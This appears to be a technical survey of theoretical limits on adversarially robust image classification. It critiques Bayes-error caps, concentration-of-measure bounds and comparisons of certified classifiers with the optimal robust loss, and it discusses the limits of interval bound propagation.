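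The first problem is that the classifier g is best against random noise, not against an adversary. On the original three points it withstands the adversary only at 0, for a robust accuracy of 0.45. The second problem is that the formula evaluates g on the blurred points instead of the original ones, so each input moves twice, once at random and once by the adversary's choice. This lowers the robust accuracy from 0.45 to 0.31.

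The formula does not establish a cap on accuracy because it calculates the adversarial loss of only one classifier. Any single classifier's loss on the true distribution is an upper bound on L*, and a cap on accuracy needs a lower bound. The proof for Gaussian classes included a lower bound, and *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a new version of it.

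The published figures for Chan raise the same problem. Zhang and Sun report a certified accuracy of 32.35% there, and a distance to the cap of at most 7.1 points on any dataset, which puts the cap for Chan below 40%. But Chan's two classes are equally common, so a constant answer has a certified accuracy of 50%. (Their later work implies a much higher cap for Chan, so the 32.35% may be a misprint.)

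### What blurring does prove

A weaker version of the argument is valid. For an example (x, y), let a be the share of N(x) that a classifier h labels y. The average of a over all examples is h's accuracy on the blurred distribution. Its robust accuracy counts an example only when h is right everywhere in N(x), which requires a = 1, so it can't exceed that average. The accuracy on the blurred distribution is in turn at most 1 minus the blurred Bayes error. This holds for every h, so

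L* ≥ Bayes error of the blurred distribution.

In other words, an adversary does at least as much damage as random noise of the same size. The three-point example gives these values:

| Quantity | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zhang and Sun's cap | 0.31 |
| The classifier g on the original points | 0.45 |
| The constant answer "A", which is optimal | 0.70 |
| Valid cap from the blurred Bayes error | 0.91 |

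For Moons, the valid cap is 100% − 9.24% = 90.76%. The network's certified loss of 15.76% is an upper bound on L*, apart from sampling error, so L* lies between 9.24% and 15.76%. The certified network is therefore at most about 6.5 points above the optimum. Zhang and Sun's cap suggests a gap of 1.5 points, but this is unproven. Since both densities are known, the optimal transport formula could determine L*.

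### Density estimation in 3,072 dimensions

Even the valid bound requires the density of each class, which nobody knows for photographs. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a bump on each sampled image and averages the bumps. The width of the bumps determines how much the classes overlap. In two dimensions, thousands of points can fill the space well enough to choose a sensible width from the data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class in 3,072 dimensions, too few to fill the space that well.

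The distances between images show how little the data constrain the answer. Deer images, for example, are on average an ℓ2 distance of 8.2 from the nearest image of another class. If each bump is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every coordinate, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the best rule for telling apart two bumps at that distance errs with probability Q(8.2), or about 10⁻¹⁶. Yet noise of that size would already hide most of the picture. Bumps wide enough to overlap would not describe photographs, and much narrower bumps would make the classes practically separate and put the cap near 100%.

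Blurring the distribution over the perturbation budget adds almost nothing by comparison. A random ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255 per coordinate moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.25 in ℓ2. Zhang and Sun estimate ordinary Bayes errors of between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, but their formula gives an error of about 32.5% for CIFAR-10. Most of that increase must come from the probability that the estimated density places between images. They do not give the width of their kernels for CIFAR-10 or show how the limit changes with that width.

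Newer estimators of the Bayes error do not fill this gap. *BOLT* (2025) derives an upper bound on the ordinary Bayes error that can be estimated from training data. An upper bound can show that a task is easy, but a cap on accuracy requires a lower bound on the error. When the perturbation budget is positive, that lower bound must also account for the adversary.

### Separated images and uncertain labels

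Zhang and Sun anticipate the objection that images of different classes are too far apart for a budget of 2/255 to matter. They reply that taking and compressing a photograph destroys information, so some labels are bound to be uncertain. They cite CIFAR-10H, a set of new human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, in which annotators disagreed on more than a third of the images.

The disagreement is real but mostly slight. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, score each image by

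1 − (share of annotators who chose the dataset's label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

The score is 0 when all annotators agree with the dataset's label, 1 when another label is equally popular, and 2 when all annotators agree on a different label. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, which means over 90% of annotators chose the dataset's label for each of them. Annotators make mistakes, and they can find an image hard to label even when its pixels determine the label, so their disagreement is only a rough guide to Bayes error.

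More importantly, labels can be uncertain even when images are well separated. If all possible inputs are grouped by their most likely label and any two groups are more than 2ε apart, then by the argument of Yang and colleagues, the nearest-group classifier gives the most likely label throughout N(x) for every x. Its adversarial loss then equals the Bayes error, and so does L*. The reply therefore supports a limit a few points below 100% on CIFAR-10. The limit could be as low as 67.49% only if many images were close to images with a different most likely label, which can't be determined from the annotators' answers.

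### The cap against measured accuracies

If the cap were valid, no network's true robust accuracy could exceed 67.49% at 2/255. The best certified accuracy at that budget is now about 65%, so certified networks have closed roughly half the gap that remained in 2023. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 67% is about half a percentage point. Certifying a network on 69% of the test set with a sound verifier would therefore refute the cap, provided the researchers had not tuned the network on those images.

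Some accuracies measured under attack already exceed the cap. They cast doubt on the cap but can't disprove it, because an attack may miss errors. AD-CERT's true robust accuracy at 2/255 lies between the 65.08% that was certified and the 68.39% measured under attack. The cap lies in the same range, so AD-CERT may or may not exceed it. Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 72% under attack.

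The results at 8/255 are harder to reconcile with the cap. The record accuracy under attack there is 74%. A classifier that withstands every change up to 8/255 also withstands every change up to 2/255, so the record network's true robust accuracy is at least as high at 2/255 as at 8/255. For the cap to hold, the attacks at 8/255 must have missed errors on at least 6.5% of the test images. That is possible, but on AD-CERT at the same budget, the attacks came within 0.85 points of the certified accuracy. The cap also falls as the budget grows, so the attacks would have to have missed even more errors.

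A limit on every classifier for a given distribution can't depend on how a classifier was trained. If extra training data helps a network exceed the cap on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the cap was wrong for those images. The record network's training on 300 million generated images is therefore not a defence of the cap, although Zhang and Sun say that any extra training data should count as part of the distribution when calculating the Bayes error.

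### Tolerating a share of errors

The follow-up paper *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) relaxes the requirement. An input counts as robust if the classifier labels it correctly and gives a different label on at most a share κ of its neighbourhood. With κ = 0.1, up to a tenth of the permitted changes may alter the prediction. Zhang and Sun call the resulting score probabilistic robust accuracy.

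The best classifier under this criterion gives each input the same label it gives to the majority of the input's neighbourhood. This suggests improving a trained network by querying it at random neighbours and taking a vote. With 100 neighbours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, voting raised the score of a network trained with data augmentation from 76.07% to 81.38%. The best training method, which concentrates on the worst of the random perturbations, scored 90.63% without voting and 90.77% with it.

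To derive a cap, Zhang and Sun argue that wherever the optimal classifier meets the relaxed criterion, it is fully robust within a smaller ℓ∞ budget of

ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/n)),

where n is the number of dimensions. With κ = 0.1, this is 0.55ε in two dimensions but only about 0.0005ε in 3,072. The cap for images is therefore close to the cap on ordinary accuracy, and the network that scored 90.63% is only 0.2 points below it. The calculation uses the formula from the earlier paper as if it were a minimum over all classifiers, so it has the same flaw.

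The high scores are also weak evidence of robustness against an adversary who searches for errors. In a linear classifier that gives equal weight to all 3,072 coordinates, random changes largely cancel out, while an adversary can push every coordinate in the same direction. An input must therefore be about 75 times as far from the decision boundary to withstand the adversary as to meet the relaxed criterion at κ = 0.1. A classifier can thus have a probabilistic robust accuracy of 90% and an adversarial loss close to 100%.

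### Limits from concentration of measure

An older argument for unavoidable errors does not use class densities. It starts from a classifier's error region, the set of inputs that the classifier mislabels. An adversary succeeds on every input within ε of that region, so the limit depends on how small this enlarged region can be. In some high-dimensional distributions, even a small region lies close to almost all inputs, a phenomenon called concentration of measure.

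For a standard normal distribution and an ℓ2 budget, the exact answer is known. If the error region has probability α, the enlarged region has probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε),

and a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane, attains this minimum. With α = 0.05, a budget of 1 raises the figure to 26%, and a budget of 3.3 raises it to 95%. In 784 dimensions a typical point is 28 from the origin, so these are small changes.

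Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether image datasets behave like this in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They assumed a minimum error α, taken from the best classifiers of the time, and searched for a region with at least that probability that would grow least under perturbation. For ℓ∞ budgets, their algorithm clustered images in the densest areas, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They proved that the best region of this form approaches the true minimum as the numbers of boxes and samples grow together, but the algorithm does not always find that region.

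On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.05, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that covered 5.94% of the test images, and 18.13% once enlarged by the budget of 8/255. They also set α to 12.7%, the error of a well-known adversarially trained network on unperturbed images. The enlarged region then covered 29.21% of the images, while attacks on the network succeeded on 52.96%. They concluded that concentration could not explain the whole loss. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the enlarged region covered 8.28% of the images and attacks succeeded on 10.70%, which suggested that the network was near the limit.

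That closeness came from the search. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, looked for half-spaces instead of boxes, using the directions in which the images vary most. On artificial Gaussian data with α = 0.5, where the true minimum is 84.13%, they obtained 84.18%, and the older method found nothing useful. For MNIST at 0.3, with α = 0.01, the estimate fell from 7.24% to 1.75%. These are the estimates for CIFAR-10 with α = 0.05:

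| ℓ∞ budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| 4/255 | 13.66% | 5.68% |
| 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |

Each search finds one region, so its result is an upper estimate of the true minimum. The half-space figures are barely above the assumed 5%, so concentration can explain almost no adversarial loss beyond that 5% at these budgets.

A different method gives a bound in the other direction. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the real images with the output of a generator, a network that turns Gaussian noise into images of a chosen class. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor of L, an adversary who can change the image by ε can reproduce the effect of any change of ε/L in the noise, where the Gaussian formula applies.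 When ε/L = 1, for example, a classifier with an ordinary error of at least 5% cannot have a robust accuracy above about 75%. The bound is proven for generated images and applies to real ones only to the extent that the generator reproduces their distribution. Robust networks were still far from the bound on images generated to resemble MNIST and ImageNet.

### Why these limits differ from L*

The concentration results don't give a lower bound on L*, because they all assume that the classifier makes some errors, while L* is a minimum over all classifiers, including any that make no errors. If α is zero, the error region can be empty, and it then stays empty for any perturbation budget.

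The concentration papers also use a different loss. L(h) compares the prediction at the altered input x′ with the original label of x, while the concentration papers compare it with the true label of x′. As Prescott and colleagues note, the two losses agree only if permitted changes never alter the true label. In the three-point example, suppose the true label switches from A to B at 0.5 and back to A at 1.5. A classifier that reproduces these labels perfectly has zero loss under the concentration definition at every budget. Under the usual definition, its loss at a budget of 0.6 is 1, because the adversary can push all three points across a boundary, while the optimum L* is 0.30.

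Zhang and Evans also object that concentration ignores labels. For two Gaussian classes, the error region that grows least is a half-space far out on one side, deep inside a single class. No sensible learning method would produce a classifier with that error region, because such a classifier would mislabel the easiest examples and correctly label the ambiguous ones near the boundary.

To fix this, they consider only error regions whose images have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. They chose this threshold because the errors of the best robust networks had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all test images. For CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 8/255 and an ordinary error of at least 8%, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time had 66% accuracy under attack, and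 the record has since risen to 74%.

The 82% limit applies only to classifiers that make as many errors as the networks of 2021, on images at least as ambiguous. It was found by a greedy search over unions of boxes, and a better search could raise it, just as using half-spaces raised the earlier estimates. Some of the drop from 90% may therefore come from the search rather than the labels.

Zhang and Evans also let a robust network abstain on the 2% of test images with scores above 0.7. (They also count about 400 images above 1.2, which is impossible if only 2% of the 10,000 exceed 0.7.) Accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. It would have risen to 60.7% if the network had failed on every image it skipped. By these figures, the most ambiguous images account for about 170 of the network's roughly 4,050 errors under attack. Nearly all the other errors were on images whose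 labels people disagree about much less.

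## Certified classifiers set directly against the optimum

In 2023, Dai and colleagues compared the best certified losses of the time with the optimal loss for the same datasets and ℓ2 budgets:

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Best certified loss | Optimal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

They concluded that certified models, like adversarially trained ones, are far from the optimum. But they compared certified losses on test images with optimal losses on training images, where a very simple classifier can reach zero loss.

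At least one of the zeros is also rounded. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone, the paper's appendix gives an optimal loss of 0.0045 on the full MNIST training set at a budget of 2.0. Those digits make up nearly a third of the dataset, and adding seven more classes cannot make them easier to classify. The ten-class optimum is therefore at least 0.0014, or about 85 of the 60,000 images, still far below 0.44.

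### Where the certified losses come from

Dai and colleagues took the certified losses from a leaderboard that Li and colleagues maintain alongside their survey. The leaderboard ranks methods by the certified accuracy their inventors reported, and includes probabilistic certificates only if their confidence is at least 99.9%.

The 0.27 on MNIST matches a certified accuracy of 73.0% from a nearest prototype classifier, which stores labelled reference points and gives each input the label of the closest one. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) gives the budget for this result as 1.58, so the 1.52 is probably a misprint. The leaderboard now has no MNIST entry at 2.0, so it is uncertain which method produced the 0.44.

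Both CIFAR-10 results come from randomized smoothing. At a budget of 1.0, the best entry is a 2019 classifier trained adversarially with extra unlabelled images, which has a certified accuracy of 40%. At 2.0, the best is a 2022 ensemble with 20.3%.

The leaderboard does not record how many test images each method used. Smoothing needs thousands of network evaluations per image, so researchers often certify only 500 or 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. With 500 images, a measured loss of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

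### Newer results at these budgets

The two CIFAR-10 entries still lead the leaderboard at their budgets. The best deterministic entry at a budget of 1.0 has a certified accuracy of 35.1%, or a loss of 0.649.

Hu and colleagues tested their newer Lipschitz-bounded networks on CIFAR-10 only up to a budget of 108/255, or about 0.42, where the lowest certified loss was 0.442. A network's certified loss never falls as the budget grows, so none of these networks could have a certified loss below 0.442 at a budget of 1.0.

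On MNIST, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* still describes the 2022 prototype classifier as the best deterministic method. The faulty GloRo certifier that Brau and colleagues discuss reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at the same budget of 1.58. If that figure were correct, it would cut the best certified loss from 0.27 to 0.016 and nearly close the gap to the optimum. A reliable comparison with L* therefore requires a correctly implemented certifier.

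### Reaching zero on the training images

Dai and colleagues computed the optimum on training images to measure how well training algorithms fit their data. That makes sense for adversarially trained networks, whose training loss they also measured, but the certified models were tested on images that were not in their training data.

Computing the optimum on the test images instead would barely change it. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 at a budget of 2.0, the optimum on the test set is 0.0025. It stays close to zero because it is taken over all classifiers, including one that already knows the label of every test image.

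The nearest-neighbour classifier from the separation argument of Yang and colleagues shows how easy the finite-sample optimum is to reach. Let d_same be the distance from an input to the nearest training image of the correct class, and d_other the distance to the nearest image of any other class. If d_same is smaller, the classifier is right throughout a radius of

(d_other − d_same) / 2.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove this for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

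For a training image, d_same is zero, so the certified radius is half the distance to the nearest image of another class. If no images conflict, all of these radii exceed the budget, so the certified training loss is zero, which equals the finite-sample optimum.

When there are conflicts, the plain nearest-neighbour classifier can do worse than the optimum. Suppose class A has points at 0 and 1 on a line, and class B has points at 1.5 and 4. The certified radii are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 1.5, respectively. At a budget of 0.3, the classifier certifies only the points at 0 and 4, so its certified loss is 1/2, while L* is 1/4. Deleting the stored point at 1.5 raises the certified radius at 1 to 1.5, because the nearest B point is then at 4. Only the deleted point still counts as an error, so the certified loss falls to the optimum of 1/4.

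The same repair works for any two-class dataset. Deleting the smallest set of examples that includes at least one from every conflicting pair leaves all remaining examples of different classes more than 2ε apart. A nearest-neighbour classifier built from the remaining examples certifies all of them, so its certified loss on the original dataset equals L*. With more classes, deleting the right examples gives the lowest loss any hard classifier can reach, but finding those examples may take too long.

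For two classes, a certified classifier can therefore match the finite-sample optimum at every ℓ2 budget without a neural network. The zeros in the 2023 comparison show only that the training images are far enough apart, not that a learning method exists that would do as well on new images.

### The same certificate on new images

A new image usually has no training image of its own class at distance zero. If the nearest training image of its own class is 8 away and the nearest of another class is 9 away, the certified radius is only 0.5.

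*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves that enough data would solve this problem. Suppose that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and that some classifier is perfectly robust at an ℓ∞ budget of δ. Images of different classes are then at least 2δ apart. If a test image has a training image of its own class within δ, the formula gives a certified radius of at least δ/2. With d pixel values per image,

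37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

training images are enough for the nearest-neighbour classifier to average at least 99% robust accuracy at a budget of δ/2. (The brackets mean rounding up.) For CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.1, that is 37 × 10^3072 images. The theorem does not show that so many are necessary, but the argument gives no useful guarantee for a dataset of 50,000.

Voráček and Hein improve on the plain nearest-neighbour classifier in two ways. They learn the stored points instead of using the training images, which gives better accuracy and robustness with fewer points. They also use a tighter certificate. Under ℓ2, the boundary between a correct prototype w and a wrong prototype v is a plane, and the distance from the input to that plane is

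(d_v² − d_w²) / (2‖w − v‖),

where d_w and d_v are the input's distances to the two prototypes. With distances of 8 and 9 and prototypes 10 apart, this gives a radius of 0.85 instead of 0.5. For a full certificate, the input must be far enough from the boundary with every wrong prototype. Voráček and Hein also exploit the fact that pixel values cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, which can make the certified radius larger still.

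This method produced the 0.27 on MNIST. Computing the exact distance to the classifier's decision boundary can take longer than computing the quick bound, but it still takes polynomial time, and the two often give the same answer. The verification gap is therefore probably only a small part of the 0.27. A closely related classifier has almost no certified loss on the MNIST training images, so the main difficulty is robustly predicting the labels of new images.

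Pixel distances work much less well on CIFAR-10, where Voráček and Hein found ℓ2 prototype classifiers uncompetitive. They switched to LPIPS, which compares images using the activations of a fixed neural network and matches human judgements of similarity more closely. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* reports a certified accuracy of 40.5% with this distance, compared with 9.8% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The LPIPS adversary can make different changes from the ℓ2 adversary, so the optimum Dai and colleagues computed does not apply to this result.

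### A bracket for the population optimum

A certified test loss and a finite-sample optimum can still be useful together, because they bound the population optimum from opposite sides.

The upper bound comes from the certified classifier. If its test images are a random sample that played no part in its training or selection, then with 95% confidence

L* ≤ certified test loss + √(ln 20 / 2n),

where n is the number of test images. The square root is a standard margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall below the true average. It is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 images and 5.5 points for 500.

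Researchers often choose settings by test accuracy, which violates the assumption behind this margin. If they picked the best of 300 networks that were all fixed before testing, ln 20 would become ln 6,000 and the margin for 10,000 images would be 2.1 points. An automatic search that uses earlier test results to choose the next network has no such simple correction.

The lower bound comes from the finite-sample optimum. Consider the best classifier for the whole distribution. Its loss on a sample is unlikely to exceed L* by more than the same margin, and the finite-sample optimum can't be higher than its loss on that sample. With 95% confidence, therefore,

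L* ≥ finite-sample optimum − √(ln 20 / 2n),

where n is now the number of images used to compute the optimum. (If L* is an infimum that no classifier reaches, the argument works with classifiers arbitrarily close to it.) For the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 at a budget of 3, the finite-sample optimum is 0.1098 and the margin is about 0.009. This gives a population optimum of at least 0.10 for that task, assuming the MNIST images are a random sample of such digits.

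On CIFAR-10, the finite-sample optimum is zero at all the budgets below, so the lower bound is also zero. The first three upper bounds use the networks of Hu and colleagues and the margin for 10,000 test images. The last two upper bounds use the smoothed classifiers on the leaderboard. These two bounds assume only 500 test images and allow for rounding and the small chance of false certificates.

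| ℓ2 budget | Best certified loss | Range for L* |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 18.3% | 0 to 19.5% |
| 72/255 | 31.4% | 0 to 32.6% |
| 108/255 | 44.2% | 0 to 45.4% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 0 to 66% |
| 2.0 | 79.7% | 0 to 85% |

These ranges are very wide. At a budget of 2.0, the upper end is only slightly below the 90% loss of a classifier that gives every image the same label.

Informal evidence suggests that L* is near the bottom of the ranges at small budgets. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* points out that human vision is usually accurate and unaffected by small changes to an image. A person is a classifier, so the best possible classifier must do at least as well. An ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows a change of about 0.018 in every pixel value, which would rarely change what a person sees. But no verifier can certify a person's answers, and this argument does not give a number for L*.

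On average, the difference between a certified test loss and a finite-sample optimum overstates the certified classifier's distance from the population optimum, because the finite-sample optimum is too low on average. The two identical Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions are an extreme case. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a certified loss of 1/2, which is the best possible, but the finite-sample optimum is usually zero. The 2023 method of comparison would therefore usually report a gap of 1/2 for an optimal classifier.

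### A fairer comparison

A fair comparison would use the same images, norm and budget for both losses, and report the certified loss on the training images as well as the test images. The difference from the finite-sample optimum then splits into two parts:

certified test loss − training optimum = [certified training loss − training optimum] + [certified test loss − certified training loss].

The first bracket measures how well the classifier fits the training images, and it can't be negative because both terms refer to the same images. The second measures how much worse the classifier does on new images. Suppose two networks both have a certified test loss of 60%, and the training optimum is zero. If the first has a certified training loss of 55%, it has barely fitted the data, and a better optimiser or architecture might help. If the second has a certified training loss of 5%, it has almost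 reached the finite-sample optimum, and fitting the training images more closely could help it very little.

Published accounts disagree about which case is typical. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) found that 1-Lipschitz networks generally seemed to have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reported that robust architectures are expressive enough to overfit the training images robustly. Hu and colleagues also saw signs of overfitting, since their larger networks had higher accuracy on unaltered images but lower certified accuracy. Papers on certified training usually report only test results, so their main tables can't settle the question.

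The report should also state the number of test images, whether the certificate is deterministic, and whether test results influenced the choice of settings. Even then, the population optimum for photographs remains unknown. Researchers can avoid that problem by using artificial data from a distribution whose L* they can calculate.

### Tests on Gaussian data

Dai and colleagues ran a small experiment with three round Gaussian classes in the plane, drawing 1,000 points from each and placing the means at a distance of 3 from the origin. They compared the finite-sample optimum with a classifier that divides the plane into three sectors, one around each mean. An adversary can cause an error exactly when a point is outside its class's sector or within the adversary's budget of the sector's edge, so this classifier's adversarial loss is easy to compute without any relaxation.

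The three-sector classifier matched the optimum up to a budget of about 2.5 with a variance of 0.05, and up to about 2.3 with a variance of 0.5. At larger budgets, the optimal classifier gives many points a probability near 1/2, or near 1/3 and 2/3 once the computation includes three-way conflicts. A hard classifier, which always gives one definite answer, can't do this, and that may explain some of the remaining gap.

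*Certifiably Robust Classifiers for Gaussian Mixtures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* builds a certified classifier around Gaussian classes. The method, called ELLIPS, fits a mean μ, a covariance matrix Σ and a frequency π to each class, and gives each input x the label with the highest score:

score = −(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − log det Σ + 2 log π.

This is quadratic discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method. With the correct parameters, it is the Bayes classifier when there is no adversary.

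The certificate follows from the fact that the scores are quadratic. Let m be the difference between the two highest scores at x. When the input moves by a distance r, the lead over any rival class is still at least

m − 2cr − br²,

where c is half the steepest slope at x of the lead over any rival, and b ≥ 0 bounds half the downward curvature (the second derivative) of any such lead. The label is therefore safe for every r up to

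m / (c + √(c² + bm)).

If all classes have the same covariance matrix, b is zero and the radius is m/2c. For two classes with identity covariance, this radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary.

The synthetic tests used between two and ten classes in two dimensions. ELLIPS's certified accuracy was close to its accuracy under PGD attacks, so its verification gap was small. ELLIPS also had higher certified accuracy than randomized smoothing with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples.

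The paper does not compare these results with L*, but L* is known for one of its settings, which has two equally common classes with identity covariance and means at a distance of 2 on either side of the origin. By the Gaussian formula, L* is Q(2 − ε), or 6.7% at a budget of 0.5 and 15.9% at 1.0. With the correct parameters, ELLIPS is the optimal linear classifier and its certificate is exact, so its certified loss equals L*. In practice, ELLIPS must estimate the parameters from data, which can move the decision boundary away from the optimum. The certificate still holds for the fitted classifier because it uses the fitted scores.

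Close agreement between certified and attack-tested accuracy does not show that a classifier is optimal. Suppose that both classes have variances of 1.5 and 0.5 along the two axes, as in the paper's tests with unequal variances, and that the line through their means lies at 45 degrees to the axes. Each mean is again 2 from the origin. ELLIPS has a linear boundary here, so an exact verifier and a perfect attack would agree on its loss, which is 15.4% at a budget of 1.0. The optimal robust classifier has a slightly rotated boundary and a loss of 14.1%. Comparing certified and attack-tested accuracy would not reveal this 1.3-point gap. On Moons, the other artificial dataset with a certified result, the known bounds allow a gap of up to about 6.5 points.

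### From Gaussian classes to photographs

To apply ELLIPS to photographs, the same paper passes each image through an encoder, a network that turns the image into a shorter list of numbers. The paper builds this encoder by taking an adversarially trained one and adding layers trained to make each class roughly Gaussian in the latent space. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L near an image, dividing the latent radius by L gives a radius for the image itself.

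On CIFAR-10, the paper reports certified accuracies of 84.5% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1.0. The last figure is slightly above the leaderboard's 40%. But the method estimates L with CLEVER, which samples the network's slopes near each image and extrapolates to the steepest one. If the estimate is too low, the radius is too large. The paper's 99.9% confidence level applies to the statistical estimate of L and doesn't prove that the network is never steeper. These figures are therefore estimates of robustness, and a loss of 59.5% at a budget of 1.0 can't serve as a certified upper bound on L*.

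The Gaussian formula does not give L* for ℓ2 changes to the original photographs either. The classes passed a statistical test for normality in the latent space, but that does not prove they are exactly Gaussian. Even if they were, the formula would give the optimum for an adversary that moves points within a ball in the latent space. The actual adversary changes pixels, and the latent points it can reach from an image need not form a ball. The encoder may also discard information that a better classifier could use.

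## Why certified classifiers fall short

A certified loss can exceed L* because the verifier's bound is loose, training did not find the best weights, or the architecture is too limited. These causes interact because certified training favors weights for which a particular verifier gives tight bounds, and those may not be the weights with the lowest adversarial loss. The first question is whether any weights meet both conditions.

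### Three points that interval arithmetic cannot fully certify

Three points lie on a line, with class A at 0 and class B at −2 and 2. A network answers A where its output f(x) is positive and B where it is negative. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at every budget below 1. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that no ReLU network of any size or shape lets interval bound propagation (IBP) certify all three points at every such budget.

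A network that is robust at every budget below 1 has f positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity f(−1) = f(1) = 0. Mirman and colleagues' proof follows the network one operation at a time and shows that, because these two inputs share an output, IBP's output range must include 0 for some input interval strictly inside [−1, 1]. At the corresponding budget, IBP cannot certify the middle point, although the network is robust there.

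A small network shows how close IBP can get. Let φ(x) rise in a straight line from 0 at x = 1 − w to 1 at x = 1 + w, and stay constant on either side. Two layers of ReLU units can compute φ, and IBP bounds it exactly. The classifier

f(x) = 1/2 − φ(x) − φ(−x)

is robust at all three points for every budget below 1. But IBP bounds φ(x) and φ(−x) separately, as if x could be near 1 and near −1 at once. As a result, it certifies the middle point only at budgets below 1 − w/2. That is 0.95 for w = 0.1 and 0.995 for w = 0.01, and no positive w closes the rest.

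For networks with one hidden layer, the limit also applies at a fixed budget. Mirman and colleagues prove that if points are 2 apart with alternating labels, IBP can't certify such a network on ⌈2/ε⌉ + 5 or more points at budget ε. At a budget of 0.5, IBP therefore fails on nine or more points. Yet a network with one hidden layer can be robust on any number of these points at every budget below 1, so IBP is the only obstacle here.

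### Why interval-certified networks can still approximate anything

Another theorem seems to contradict the three-point result. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain and any δ > 0, a ReLU network can approximate the function so that IBP's bounds on every box are within δ of the function's true range on that box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends this to most activation functions in use, including sigmoid and tanh.

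The two results are compatible because the second allows an error of δ. The three-point theorem requires proofs up to the budget at which the classes touch, where the margin shrinks to zero and no error is tolerable. At a fixed smaller budget, some margin remains, so an error δ smaller than that margin is tolerable.

Benchmarks use budgets well below the point of contact. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, while the larger of the usual budgets is 8/255, or about 0.031. Suppose a network computes the distance from the input to the nearest training image of each class. For any input within 0.031 of a training image, the distance to that image's class is at most 0.031, and the distance to any other class is at least 0.181. IBP therefore certifies every training image if its error on each distance is below 0.07. The approximation theorem guarantees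 that such a network exists, so the lowest possible certified loss on the training set is zero even with IBP, the loosest common verifier. The three-point theorem therefore cannot explain the low certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at this budget, although Mirman and colleagues offer it as an explanation.

Network size might explain why certified classifiers fall short of the optimal loss. The known constructions of networks with accurate interval bounds grow exponentially with the size of the domain, and Wang and colleagues prove that no efficient general construction exists. Accurate interval bounds give the range of the function a network computes. For a given network with outputs between 0 and 1, estimating that range to within δ is trivial when δ is at least 1/2, but for any smaller δ it is harder than an NP-complete problem, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Converting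 a robust network into one that IBP can certify is therefore hard in the worst case. The theorem doesn't give the size of network that photographs would need, so the lowest certified loss of any particular architecture remains unknown.

### Tighter relaxations have limits too

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask which piecewise linear functions have a network whose bounds are exact on every box. Tighter relaxations can be exact for more functions of one variable. IBP can be exact for every such function that only rises or only falls, but not for |x|. Linear relaxations can also be exact for every convex function, including |x|. Multi-neuron relaxations, which bound several units jointly, can be exact for all piecewise linear functions of one variable.

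Relaxations that treat units separately cannot give exact bounds even for a two-variable function as simple as max(x, y). The obvious network computes this function as y + ReLU(x − y). When x and y both lie between 0 and 1, x − y ranges from −1 to 1, so the tightest straight line above the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. This gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1.

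Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network avoids the problem. Close enough to some point on the diagonal x = y, each unit either never switches on or off, or does so exactly on the diagonal. The whole network can then be replaced by the obvious network without loosening the bounds, so the same error returns. The failure is odd because the function rises with both inputs, which makes its exact maximum on any box easy to find at the top corner.

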